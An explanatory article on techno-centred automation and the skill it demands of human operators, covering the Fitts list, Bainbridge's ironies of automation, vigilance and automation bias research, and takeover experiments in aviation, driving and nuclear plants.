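# Techno-centred automation and the skill it demands of human operators

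## What is techno-centred automation?

Techno-centred automation is a design approach in which engineers start with the machine and then fit people in around it. It is used in factories, process plants, aircraft and, more recently, office software. Its effect on a job is easiest to see in a control room.

An operator who runs a plant such as an oil refinery by hand mostly adjusts setpoints, the target values for each temperature, flow and pressure. The operator knows the limits of some setpoints by heart and deals with them one at a time. Martin, Kivinen and colleagues (1991), in *Appropriate Automation Integrating Technical, Human, Organizational, Economic and Cultural Factors*, give the example of temperature 703, which must never go above 435 degrees because coke would build up in one of the vessels. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, adds that manual operators may come into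 the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift starts, to get a feel for what the process is doing.

The company then installs a computer to optimise the whole plant. It outputs corrections to all the setpoints at once, such as temperature 703 up to 439, flow 695 up by 0.7 per cent and pressure 706 down by 0.8 bar. The changes may well balance one another, but the screen doesn't show how, and the operator sees only that one of them breaks a known limit. Management still holds the operator responsible for upsets. According to Martin and colleagues, operators in this position tend to play safe and ignore the computer.

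If engineers go further and let the computer make the changes itself, Bainbridge writes, the operator is left to monitor whether the system is working correctly and, if it isn't, to call a more experienced operator or take over. Martin and colleagues wrote that in electric power generation, the job already consisted mainly of waiting for emergencies.

In techno-centred automation, engineers start from what machines can do and leave people the remaining tasks, including waiting while the machine runs and dealing with every failure. Nobody designs the operator's job as a whole. Bainbridge called the result "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and argued that it can take more skill than the manual job did. Human-centred automation is the opposite: designers settle the person's role, skills and support from the start and fit the machine to them. How much the machine does is a separate matter. A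 plant that runs almost entirely by itself can still be human-centred if somebody worked out early on what its operators would do all day and what they would need to know when it stopped.

### Operators, levels and takeovers

An operator here is the person responsible for running or supervising an automated system. Plant controllers and pilots are the classic cases, but a driver using lane-keeping and a clinician using a diagnostic program are operators too. When the operator's work shifts from controlling by hand to directing and monitoring the automation, engineers call this supervisory control. A recent commentary, *AI and the ironies of automation*, describes the same arrangement in white-collar work, where AI agents do the job and a human monitors them and may step in if something goes wrong.

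Function allocation is the decision about which tasks go to people and which to machines. Inagaki (2003) points out in *Adaptive Automation* that a task need not go entirely to one or the other. The usual measure is a ten-point scale of levels of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised in 1978. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests a single course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto it. At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the human.

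One machine can be at different levels for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The collision-avoidance system on an airliner detects other aircraft and analyses the conflict without help, then tells the pilots to climb. Inagaki puts it at level 4 for both decision and action, because it cannot move the aircraft itself and pilots may disregard its advice when they are sure that it is wrong. By the same reasoning, the refinery computer began at level 4 and ended somewhere near level 7. The scale is useful for describing a system but less useful for predicting how people will perform with it. Jamieson and Skraaning complain of a "frustrating discrepancy" between the predictions of such models and what happens in real operations.

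Control also passes between people and automation over time. Airline pilots usually steer the aircraft and manage its height themselves during take-off, often give both functions to the automation in cruise, and may take one back for the descent. A takeover is the moment when a person must resume control or judgement from the machine. Many takeovers are routine. The awkward ones come without warning, and they can happen even when the automation is working perfectly. Inagaki describes a crew who have set up an automatic landing from the south when air traffic control tells them that strong winds now require an approach from the north. The runway has no equipment for automatic landing in that direction, and the ground beneath the approach is mountainous, so the pilots must disengage the autopilot and fly the harder approach by hand, short of time.

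### The Fitts list and the leftover rule

The best-known method of function allocation dates from 1951, when ten psychologists under Paul Fitts of Ohio State University wrote a research plan for American air traffic control. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) compared what people and machines of the day did well, in eleven statements that became known as the Fitts list.

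| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
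| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Taken literally, the list means that each task should go to whoever does it better. Under the even simpler leftover rule, designers automate every function they can, and operators are left with the functions for which no technology exists.

Both rules assign a task to a person if no machine can do it, and to a machine if the machine does it better. They differ on tasks that a machine can do but a person does better. For example, an inspection camera might find most flaws in a casting, while a trained inspector finds nearly all of them. A designer following the Fitts list would keep the inspector, but one following the leftover rule would install the camera and ask the inspector to deal with the castings it cannot classify.

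The two approaches also differ over monitoring. Fitts and colleagues considered four arrangements, ranging from fully automatic control to control by people with better displays. They doubted the one in which a human monitors automatic equipment, because people who sit inactive for long periods become bored and inattentive, and somebody who hasn't been following the traffic cannot make intelligent decisions about it in an emergency. They recommended that machines monitor people. The leftover rule tends to leave people monitoring machines, because designers cannot automate the detection of failures they did not foresee.

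Cost can override either rule. Inagaki, following William Rouse, describes an economic strategy in which a person keeps a task if hiring that person costs less than automating it. Like the leftover rule, this strategy takes no account of whether the resulting set of tasks makes sense to the person doing them. Similar thinking survives in current practice. *Function allocation myths process and emerging methods*, a review from Idaho National Laboratory, starts the process with two questions, whether complete automation is mandatory and whether it is achievable. The designer divides tasks between people and machines only if the answer to one of them is no. That division may be careful and humane, but the process still treats human involvement as the exception.

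Critics have judged the Fitts list almost as harshly as the leftover rule. It is general and contains no numbers, and most of the human performance data needed to apply it to a particular system do not exist. It is also static, although a person who does a task better than a machine in the morning may do it worse after a long shift. Bainbridge thought the list "no longer sufficient" because it leaves out how person and computer work together, and how to maintain the operator's skill and motivation. In 1962, Fitts himself called the attempt "trivial and somewhat misleading".

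de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend it as a theory that captures the main regularity in what engineers automate. They also show that the 1951 report contained warnings for which later writers got the credit, among them that a pilot who leans on the autopilot may lose some skill in flying by hand. Their defence is persuasive as far as it goes, but they defend the list as an account of decisions that designers make, and say outright that its aim is not to guide engineering. A good description of what designers do can be a poor guide to what they should do.

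Comparing people and machines task by task has a further difficulty. As machines improve, tasks move from the left column of the table to the right, and the Fitts list and the leftover rule disagree in fewer cases. The psychologist Nehemiah Jordan saw in 1963 that, to the extent that a person is comparable to a machine, a machine can replace that person. He accepted the facts in the list but wanted to drop the comparison. He considered people and machines complementary and thought that design should focus on the combination of the two.

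### How the term arose

Techno-centred automation was criticised before it had that name. Hollnagel (2023) quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1964 wrote of "gadget worshippers" impatient with human undependability. Bainbridge referred only to the "classic" approach to automation. Martin and colleagues had named it "the technocentric approach" by 1990, when they gave the plenary lecture behind their paper at the world congress of the International Federation of Automatic Control, the main professional body for control engineers.

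They applied it to a factory where management leaves the organisation of production as it is and automates the setting and operation of machine tools almost completely, hoping to cut direct labour costs and control the process more tightly. Martin and colleagues doubted that this "unmanned factory" would succeed. The software was too expensive and risky for many smaller firms, the plant would adapt poorly to new products, and the more complex it became, the more often it would break down and need highly skilled people to repair it. They proposed instead "appropriate automation", which considers the social and economic setting of a system as well as its technology. Like Jordan, they wanted engineers to treat people and computers as complementary rather than comparable. They added that a person can carry responsibility only with both the knowledge to master the situation and the authority to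 act on it, a condition the refinery operator plainly fails to meet.

Twelve years after the lecture, in a report for the same federation, *IFAC 2002 Milestone Report for the area "Social Impact of Automation"*, Mårtensson and Černetič (2002) distinguished the traditional techno-centric approach, rooted in Western rationalism, from two main alternatives. The human-centred approach, which has a strong British tradition, grew out of ergonomics and aims for the best working partnership between a person and a control system, often by having users try out mock-ups and prototypes. The socio-technical approach goes back to the Tavistock Institute in London and aims to design the whole organisation of work.

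Martin and colleagues describe a refinery extension that shows the difference. The project doubled the number of processing plants, and a local upset in one could spread rapidly to the others, so the control-room operators had to cooperate closely. The designers chose 13-inch screens over the more fashionable 19-inch ones so that even short operators could see each other over the consoles while seated. This is human-centred design in the narrow sense of fitting equipment to its users. But the operators also belonged to two subteams with separate supervisors, which blocked the communication that the screens were meant to allow. The remedy was common training and supervision, a socio-technical change that involved no equipment. In practice the schools overlap, and Mårtensson and Černetič themselves noted that techno-centric methods had begun to take in human and social questions.

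Trentesaux and Millot (2016) later made the sharpest version of this criticism in *A Human-Centred Design to Break the Myth of the "Magic Human"*, which is about intelligent manufacturing systems, factories in which software does much of the planning and control. They argue that designers ignore the operator while everything runs correctly, then assume the same operator has "magic capabilities" to fix difficult situations, even without the information needed to make the decision. Their remedy is to define the operator's role early in the design. The phrase has remained in use, at least among their colleagues. The French university UPHF runs a project that aims to stop designers treating the operator as a "Magic Human", and Pacaux-Lemoine, Trentesaux and colleagues have tested cooperative alternatives in experiments, in *Designing intelligent manufacturing systems through Human-Machine Cooperation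 principles*. Human-centred research has meanwhile turned to machine learning. For example, *Human-centred AI for Industry 5.0 (HUMAI5.0)* (Passalacqua, 2024) presents a six-step design framework.

### The designers' side

"Techno-centred" is a term used mostly by critics of the approach. They popularised it while arguing for an alternative, so readers should treat their description with a little caution. Trentesaux and Millot say that the approach "voluntarily ignores" the operator, which is a claim about motive. Martin and colleagues instead point to the deadlines of plant design projects, which leave almost no time for human and organisational questions, and to the training of engineers, since most technical schools did not require them to study these questions. A designer can therefore produce a techno-centred system without holding any view about people.

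Designers also have several good reasons of their own to automate. Fitts and colleagues noted that even under ideal conditions, a person needs more than a tenth of a second to start moving a control after a signal. Machines respond faster and more uniformly, make fewer errors in routine work and don't get bored. The same psychologists doubted that people could monitor machines, but they were just as firm that safety should not depend mainly on human alertness. They cited the railways, which had long relied on people to keep traffic moving and mainly on automatic equipment to prevent collisions. Mårtensson and Černetič also include safer work and transport among the things automation can provide.

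Sometimes the case for more automation is very strong. In 1995 a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia. Its pilots reacted immediately to a warning that they were too close to the ground, but they failed to retract the speed brakes they had extended for the descent. Inagaki judges that a mechanism that retracted the brakes automatically at full thrust could have prevented the crash, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and speed brakes at once.

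Cutting costs is a weaker reason for techno-centred automation than it looks. Martin and colleagues reported that the German machine industry employed 144 indirect workers (those not directly engaged in production) for every 100 direct workers, while well-organised firms with comparable products employed only 90. If these figures are right, much of the waste was in indirect labour rather than the direct labour that techno-centred managers were trying to save.

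Whether automation removes human error is harder to judge. Bainbridge observed that designers make errors too, and that these can be a major source of operating problems, though people who had collected figures were reluctant to publish them because they were so hard to interpret. She still wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment, for failures that develop within seconds and without warning, as some do in a pressurised-water nuclear reactor. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

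## Why does covering for a machine take more skill than doing the whole job?

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, partially melted down, and investigators listed operator error among the causes. Managers, designers and regulators responded by calling for systems without human operators, according to Strauch's *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2018). Bainbridge's five-page paper was among those that explained why removing operators could make things worse. By late 2016, Google Scholar listed 1,800 works that cited it.

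A designer who thinks operators are unreliable and inefficient automates as much as possible and leaves the operator to monitor the process and take over when needed. A takeover usually comes when something is already wrong, so Bainbridge argued that the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average. Manual operators also had to deal with such problems, but they were in practice and knew what the plant had been doing for the last few hours, while the supervisor of an automatic plant has neither advantage.

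### What the operator needs at a takeover

If temperature 703 at the refinery has to come down by ten degrees, an experienced operator makes very few adjustments, and the temperature moves smoothly and quickly to its new value. A novice turns the heat down too far, then up too far, and the temperature swings around the target. Much of the difference is in gain (how far to move a control for a given error) and timing. Bainbridge thought that gain and timing suffer most when a physical skill goes unused. A former expert who has only monitored the process for some years may therefore control it like a novice when taking over.

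Rusty operators also find it harder to tell what is wrong. They have to wait and see what each adjustment does, and if the temperature changes unexpectedly, the cause may be a fault in the plant or just a clumsy adjustment. Correcting their own mistakes then adds to their work while they are still trying to diagnose the problem.

In a new situation, the operator needs not only manual skill but also enough understanding of the process to invent a response. People who learn a plant by running it build up beliefs about how it behaves, and use them to work out strategies to try. Somebody who only monitors the machine has little chance to do this, because such knowledge grows through use and through feedback on whether it worked. Knowledge that is rarely needed is also hard to recall, like a school subject years after the exam. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for running the plant. Bainbridge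 expected that trainees without practical exercises would understand and remember little of the theory, because they could not connect it to their work.

Finally, the operator needs to know what is happening now. *Processes underlying human performance* (Bainbridge, 1998) gives an example from air traffic control. Two airliners are flying between the same two points at 31,000 feet. The controller's paper strips show that the one behind is faster and will reach the next point only two minutes after the other. The controller compares these figures and sees that the faster aircraft is overtaking the other, so one of them must change height immediately.

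An experienced operator mostly keeps conclusions in mind, rather than figures. Each conclusion guides what the operator looks at next, which in turn changes their picture of the situation. Air traffic controllers have to build this picture from scratch at the start of a shift, but afterwards they can fit each new aircraft into it. An operator who suddenly takes over from a machine has no such picture. All the numbers may be on the screen, but the operator has not yet worked out what they mean together and, if there is no time to do so, must act on very little information.

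### The impossible task

These demands remain even if the operator only has to watch the automation and call a supervisor when it goes wrong. The supervisor may be out of practice too, and the operator still needs to know what the process should be doing, which is difficult in a batch process, where temperatures and pressures follow a set course over time. People are also poor at watching for rare events, so the plant needs automatic alarms, and someone then has to notice if the alarms fail.

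A controller that works well can hide a fault by correcting for it. *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) describes a China Airlines Boeing 747 that slowly lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. The autopilot compensated for the pull to the right until it could correct no further. By then the crew had no time to find the cause, and the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it. A pilot flying by hand would have had to correct more and more, and would probably have wondered why.

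Bainbridge wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task" when a computer makes the decisions. A company installs the computer because it decides faster than a person, takes more variables into account and applies its criteria more exactly. The operator therefore cannot check in real time whether the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is hard to see why human judgement should determine whether its decisions are accepted.

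This claim is a little too strong, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. The refinery operator could not have worked out the best combination of setpoints, but could see at once that 439 degrees was above the limit for temperature 703. Operators may also know things that nobody has entered into the computer, for example that a maintenance crew has taken a pump apart. The task is impossible, though, if they have no independent way to test the result, or if the test takes longer than the process allows. Bainbridge's own answer was that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow. That may mean giving up some of the efficiency the company bought the computer for.

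People who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks largely by themselves, now face the same difficulty. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce plans and actions faster than their users can meaningfully review them, even though each request for approval requires expert judgement. Experienced programmers cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. The tests provide a kind of independent check, but they can miss errors they weren't written to catch.

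### Living off manual skill

These weaknesses may not show when a plant is first automated. Bainbridge reported some concern that the automated systems of the early 1980s were "riding on their skills", meaning the skills of the former manual operators who now monitored them. These operators had learned how the plant behaved by running it. Their successors would start as monitors, so nobody could expect them to know the same things.

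If she was right, an automated system's early safety record is a poor guide to its later one. A company could run the system for years and conclude that its operators cope well with taking over, then find that they no longer do once the last of those who had learned to do the job manually have retired. Trials that use experienced staff would have the same flaw.

Some software engineers see a similar risk in their own work. In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that some of its employees were worried about losing the deeper skills they need to write and criticise code. Their worry doesn't prove that they have lost those skills, and they had at least acquired them. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people who learn a task with AI may never develop the foundations they would need to step in.

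### Why unforeseen faults are the hardest

Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, published a theory in 1983 that helps to explain why the leftover cases are so demanding. In *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* he distinguished three kinds of behaviour:

- **Skill-based behaviour** runs smoothly without conscious attention, as in riding a bicycle. People usually cannot explain how they do it.
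- **Rule-based behaviour** applies a stored rule to a familiar situation. The rule may come from experience, from a colleague or from a written procedure.
- **Knowledge-based behaviour** begins when no rule fits. People must then state their goal, work out from their understanding of the system what is happening, and test possible plans in their heads or by trial and error.

Rasmussen uses "skill" more narrowly than Bainbridge, who uses it for any level of ability from beginner to expert. He used a flowmeter to show how skill differs from following rules and from reasoning. An operator holding the flow at its setpoint follows the needle continuously, much as a driver keeps to a lane. The operator may also read the meter by rule, adjusting the flow if it is wrong while the valve is open, or recalibrating the meter if it shows a flow while the valve is closed. If the meter still shows the same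 flow after recalibration, no rule applies. The operator then has to work out where the liquid could be going, and may suspect a leak.

At Three Mile Island the operators found this last step very hard. One of them told Congress he had interpreted a gauge according to the emergency procedure, which covered only the accidents the designers had anticipated. Another said the crew were still trying to decide which procedure to follow, although nobody had written one for what was happening.

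*Ecological Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) distinguishes events by how familiar they are to operators and whether designers anticipated them. Operators meet familiar events often and learn to handle them. Designers provide procedures or automatic controls for the rarer events they anticipate. When nobody anticipated an event, the operator has to improvise, usually by knowledge-based reasoning. This is slow and laborious and goes one step at a time, whereas perception is fast and takes in many things at once. Reasoning is also more prone to error, because working memory holds so little. Rasmussen added that people in this position tend to pursue a single line of thought and seldom go back to try another.

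An experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik shows how reasoning goes wrong. He asked people to judge size either by eye or by arithmetic. More of them got exactly the right answer by arithmetic, but the arithmetic answers varied over ten times as much as those made by eye. Vicente and Rasmussen also describe reviews at Risø of 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air transport accidents. In these reviews, the errors that caused accidents arose when operators faced situations that designers had not anticipated or could not have anticipated.

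However, experts sometimes handle a crisis by recognising it rather than reasoning it through. Gary Klein and his colleagues analysed more than a hundred non-routine decisions in firefighting, military operations and engineering design, and found that experts often recognised a familiar kind of situation and quickly thought of a plausible response. Pilots may do something similar. Bainbridge cites an experiment by René Amalberti in which pilots diagnosing faults gave only one or two possible explanations in 80 per cent of their responses. So operators do not necessarily have to reason from first principles when a fault is new to the designer. But this kind of recognition depends on having seen many cases, and supervising a reliable machine does not provide that experience.

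Bainbridge thought Rasmussen's theory fell short as a full account of such work because it left out how people build up an overview of a changing situation. Her objection implies that a sudden takeover is even harder, because an operator who has to reason about an unfamiliar fault must also build this overview from nothing, and both take time. She also rejected Strauch's view that her paper had grown out of Rasmussen's ideas.

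### A worked example

The following figures are invented. A plant has 1,000 disturbances a year, of which 900 are routine and 100 are hard. An operator who handles all of them fails in 2 per cent of the routine cases and 20 per cent of the hard ones. The company then installs a machine that handles the routine cases and fails in 0.2 per cent of them. The operator keeps the hard cases but gets less practice, and now fails in 30 per cent of them. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the operator lost no skill.

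| Failures in a year | Operator does everything | Machine takes routine cases | Machine takes routine cases, no skill lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 routine cases | 18 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 100 hard cases | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| All cases | 38 | about 32 | about 22 |
| Operator's failure rate | 3.8% | 30% | 20% |

The plant as a whole does better, with about 32 failures instead of 38, but the operator's failure rate rises from 3.8 per cent to 30 per cent, which looks like a collapse in performance when viewed alone. Most of the increase occurs because the operator no longer handles the 900 easy cases, which had concealed a 20 per cent failure rate on the hard ones. Only the rise from 20 to 30 per cent comes from lack of practice. That adds ten failures a year, offsetting more than half of the 16 that the machine could have prevented.

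The gain disappears when the operator fails in more than about 36 per cent of the hard cases. To find this point, take the old failure rate on hard cases and add the improvement on each routine case, multiplied by the number of routine cases for every hard one:

20% + 9 × (2% − 0.2%) = 36.2%

The larger the share of routine work, the more operator skill a plant can lose before its total failures rise. If 990 of the 1,000 disturbances were routine, the machine would reduce total failures even if the operator failed in every hard case. This helps show how accident rates can fall, as Norman says they did when airliners became more automated, while each takeover becomes more likely to go wrong.

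All this assumes that every failure does the same amount of damage. In the original example, automation prevents about 16 routine failures and adds 10 hard ones, so the plant is worse off if a hard failure does more than about 1.6 times as much damage as a routine one. In a refinery or an aircraft, a hard failure could easily do far more damage than that.

### Human variability as an asset

Before automation, the operator in the example rescued the plant from 80 hard disturbances a year. An accident record would list the 38 failures and none of the rescues. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) accuse their own discipline, which studies how people work with machines, of a similar bias. They argue that variation in human performance is "an indispensable asset", but that the discipline treats it as a liability to eliminate or control. Designers always work from an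 incomplete picture of the job, and the system runs because people adapt to whatever is missing from it.

One example comes from a study by Richard Cook and David Woods of operating theatres that had introduced new equipment for monitoring patients on heart-lung bypass. Before every operation, technicians had to plug in the cables, label each channel, set the sensors to zero and call up a particular window so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Staff called the result the "normal" screen, although it appeared only because they had set it up. Someone unaware of this work might have concluded that the equipment did the job by itself.

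The example strengthens Bainbridge's case, since people who rarely intervene also get little practice at adapting. But Hollnagel and Dekker describe cases and do not count how often adaptation helps or harms. The same variability produces the operator's 18 routine failures. Adapting also requires information, and even very capable pilots will struggle to improvise around a mechanism they don't know exists. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, airlines and pilots did not know about software that could push the aircraft's nose down, and Boeing had insisted that pilots moving from earlier 737s needed no extra training.

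### How much of the argument holds?

Part of Bainbridge's argument holds whatever psychologists discover about skill. If a machine takes the easy cases, those left to the operator are harder on average. A machine that took the hardest cases would make the operator's job easier, and some of the studies Bainbridge cites suggest that this can happen. In one, people controlled a single process better by hand, but in a complex cockpit simulator they did better with an autopilot. In another, pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because they didn't also have to steer. Automation can therefore help operators in an emergency if it keeps working.

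Whether operators lose skill, how quickly they lose it, and whether routine work prepares them for hard cases at all are empirical questions. If routine work and hard cases have little in common, the operator in the worked example would still fail in 20 per cent of hard cases after automation, and the plant would keep the whole gain. Bainbridge relied on a few studies and on general findings about memory, which support the direction of the effect but not its size. Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel had also found that people detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automatic one.

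Norman accepts that operators become isolated, but he attributes the problem to poor feedback and thinks Bainbridge's readers blame the wrong thing. He imagines a captain who hands control either to an autopilot or to the first officer. In both cases, the captain is no longer flying the aircraft. The first officer would probably mention having to correct more and more, while the autopilot would compensate without alerting the captain. Norman concludes that such machines are intelligent enough to take over the work but not to give adequate feedback about it, and he would make them either simpler or more intelligent.

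An autopilot that reported what it was doing would help the crew keep an overview, but it would give them no practice in flying. Conversation between colleagues is also a less reliable model than Norman's thought experiment suggests. He cites a United Airlines simulator study in which captains pretended to become incapacitated during the approach, without making it obvious, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground.

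Bainbridge recognised that the problem is less serious in some systems. If operators can leave a process alone for several minutes, they have time to work out what is happening before they act. If the plant is cheap and simple to shut down, the automation can stop it and operators do not have to take over. Where alarms are frequent, operators get plenty of practice in their normal work. The problem is therefore worst in a system that rarely fails and that nobody can safely stop, such as an airliner in flight. Bainbridge thought such successful systems might need the greatest investment in training.

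Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, warn against applying these findings directly to automated business processes, because most of the research concerns people controlling complex technical systems, often in emergencies. A clerk who takes over an insurance claim from a program does not need to judge the size and timing of control adjustments, a skill that fades without practice, and usually does not have to act immediately. But the clerk still has to understand how claims work, and someone who has only seen the claims the program could not handle may not know what an ordinary one looks like.

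## Can people watch a reliable machine and take over in time?

An operator has to notice that something is wrong before taking over. Suppose the refinery computer now controls the whole plant. A faulty sensor reads several degrees low, so temperature 703 slowly rises above its limit of 435 degrees. Other instruments show signs of trouble, but no alarm sounds. The operator may miss the fault, or handle it badly, for four reasons.

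### Four ways to fail

An operator several hours into a quiet shift may look at the display without noticing that it has changed. Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens, often starts to decline within half an hour. Many psychologists now think this is because continuous watching is hard mental work that wears people out, though psychologists used to blame low arousal in a monotonous job. People also come to expect no signal, so they want stronger evidence before they report one.

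Complacency means checking a machine too seldom because it has been reliable. It concerns where operators direct their attention, so it appears mostly when several tasks compete for it. An alert operator may be busy with another part of the plant. It is sensible to check reliable machines somewhat less often, because an operator who checked every controller equally often would neglect the ones that give trouble. A missed fault therefore does not prove complacency, because even an operator who divided their attention as well as possible would miss a few.

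The operator may also look in the right place and still follow the computer. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it fails to flag, even when other evidence contradicts it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a simulated flying task with gauges that were always right. Half of them also had an automatic aid that sometimes made mistakes, and they apparently consulted it instead of reading the gauges. When the aid failed to announce an event, they responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, against 97 per cent for students with only the gauges. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, about 65 per cent of responses followed the aid.

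Finally, the operator may see the rising temperature at once but not know what it means. Situation awareness is knowing what is happening in a system, what it means and what will probably happen next. Operators build it by controlling a process themselves, and may lack it if they have only received information. The out-of-the-loop problem occurs when operators perform worse at takeover because they were not actively controlling the system.

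### The founding experiments

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force worried that radar operators hunting submarines were missing echoes late in their watches. *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948) describes how the psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the job with a single pointer on a plain white clock face. The pointer moved one step every second, but twelve times every half hour it jumped two steps. Each observer watched alone for two hours and pressed a key at each double jump. Observers missed about 16 per cent of the jumps in the first half hour, 26 per cent in the second, and 27 and 28 per cent in the last two, so most of the decline came early.

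Participants in Mackworth's clock test only had to watch. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied people who had other tasks as well. In their first experiment, 24 people without flying experience steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand, while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. Participants had to catch any fault that the system missed. For some, the system's reliability stayed at either 87.5 or about 56 per cent throughout. For others, it switched between these values every ten minutes.

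People with the constant system caught only 33 per cent of the faults it missed, while those with the variable system caught 82 per cent. In a second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch, and the automation no longer made them worse at it, which is good evidence that the problem was divided attention rather than tiredness. People are more likely to look elsewhere when a machine performs steadily, because no changes in its performance remind them to check it. But even the better version of the system missed one fault in eight, a rate no refinery would tolerate, so we can infer little from the experiment about machines that fail once a year.

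In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) looked at what happens after people know that the machine has failed. Participants made navigation decisions for a car trip, either alone or with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules. Depending on the group, the program recommended a choice, acted with the participant's approval, acted unless the participant vetoed it, or made every decision itself. The program then broke down, and everyone had to decide alone.

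After the breakdown, people who had relied on full automation took longer to make their first decisions than those who had worked by hand. The delay was smaller for people who had used intermediate levels of automation. Participants with the automated system had taken in the facts about as well as the others but understood them less well, which Endsley and Kiris attribute to processing the information passively. Poor vigilance and complacency about checking don't explain the delay, because everyone knew about the breakdown.

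### Taking over a car

Driving researchers have measured takeovers more often than anyone else. In a typical experiment, a simulated car drives itself while the driver reads or plays a game, then signals the driver to take over because of an obstacle ahead. Takeover time usually runs from this signal to the driver's first movement of the wheel or pedals. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car covers more than 80 metres in that time.

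Average takeover times ranged from under a second to almost twenty seconds across experimental conditions. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They were slower with a phone or other device in their hands. Times also varied more between drivers when the average was longer, so a car that gives everyone the average time would give many of them too little.

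Drivers who see an obstacle ahead can brake within two seconds without knowing whether another car is close behind, so a fast response is not necessarily a good one. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found that drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to take over when there was no emergency. That is probably closer to the time people want for working out what is happening on the road. Weaver and DeLucia (2022) pooled takeover experiments in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* and found that drivers who had been busy with another task took over less well.

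A car that steers and brakes but requires constant supervision may not ask for help, so the driver may have to notice the problem alone. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 76 people supervise a car that steered almost perfectly for half an hour on a test track. It then failed to avoid an object in its lane, either a stationary car or a large bag. Twenty-one drivers hit the object even though they were looking at it. Some said they had expected the car to avoid it. Reminders to watch the road had not prevented these crashes.

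Drivers on public roads do not always watch either. In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) analysed 290 occasions when Tesla owners switched off Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. The owners looked away from the road more before switching it off than afterwards. These were ordinary takeovers that drivers chose to make, so they do not show how well people cope with a failure. Most takeover experiments do test emergencies, but they rely on a few similar ones and often repeat them until drivers know what to expect.

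### The lumberjack effect

If more automation makes takeovers worse, designers have to weigh the help it gives while it works against people's poorer performance when it fails. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares this trade-off to felling trees, because a taller tree falls harder.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues tested this in *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* (2014) by pooling 18 experiments. They ranked systems by degree of automation (DOA), which is higher when the machine does more of a task and when it does the later parts, such as choosing and acting rather than gathering information. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise the results in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, reporting that with a higher DOA, people performed better and had less work in routine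 conditions, but had poorer situation awareness and performed worse when the automation failed.

The losses were most likely once a machine selected actions as well as analysing information. At the refinery, a display that shows how close each temperature is to its limit only analyses information, while a computer that recommends 439 degrees selects an action. If the finding holds generally, designers could get much of the benefit of automation without most of the loss by leaving the choice of action to the operator. But that depends on whether results from experiments with novices apply to control rooms.

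### The nuclear experiments

Jamieson and Skraaning note in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and one of those four used military personnel on a task outside their expertise. They found little sign of the trade-off across the four. They then added results from their own work with professional nuclear operators in full-scope simulators, which reproduce an entire control room.

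In the main experiment in Jamieson and Skraaning's *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), eight licensed crews tested a plant's pressure relief system. They followed the test procedure at four degrees of automation. At the lowest, they worked by hand, and at each higher degree a computer did more of the procedure. During each test, a valve failed to close and the crew had to deal with it.

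Jamieson and Skraaning found that crews with more automation had higher measured situation awareness. They found no effect of automation on workload or on how well the crews handled the stuck valve. These results don't match the lumberjack model, which predicts that crews with more automation will know less about the plant, have less work and respond worse to a failure.

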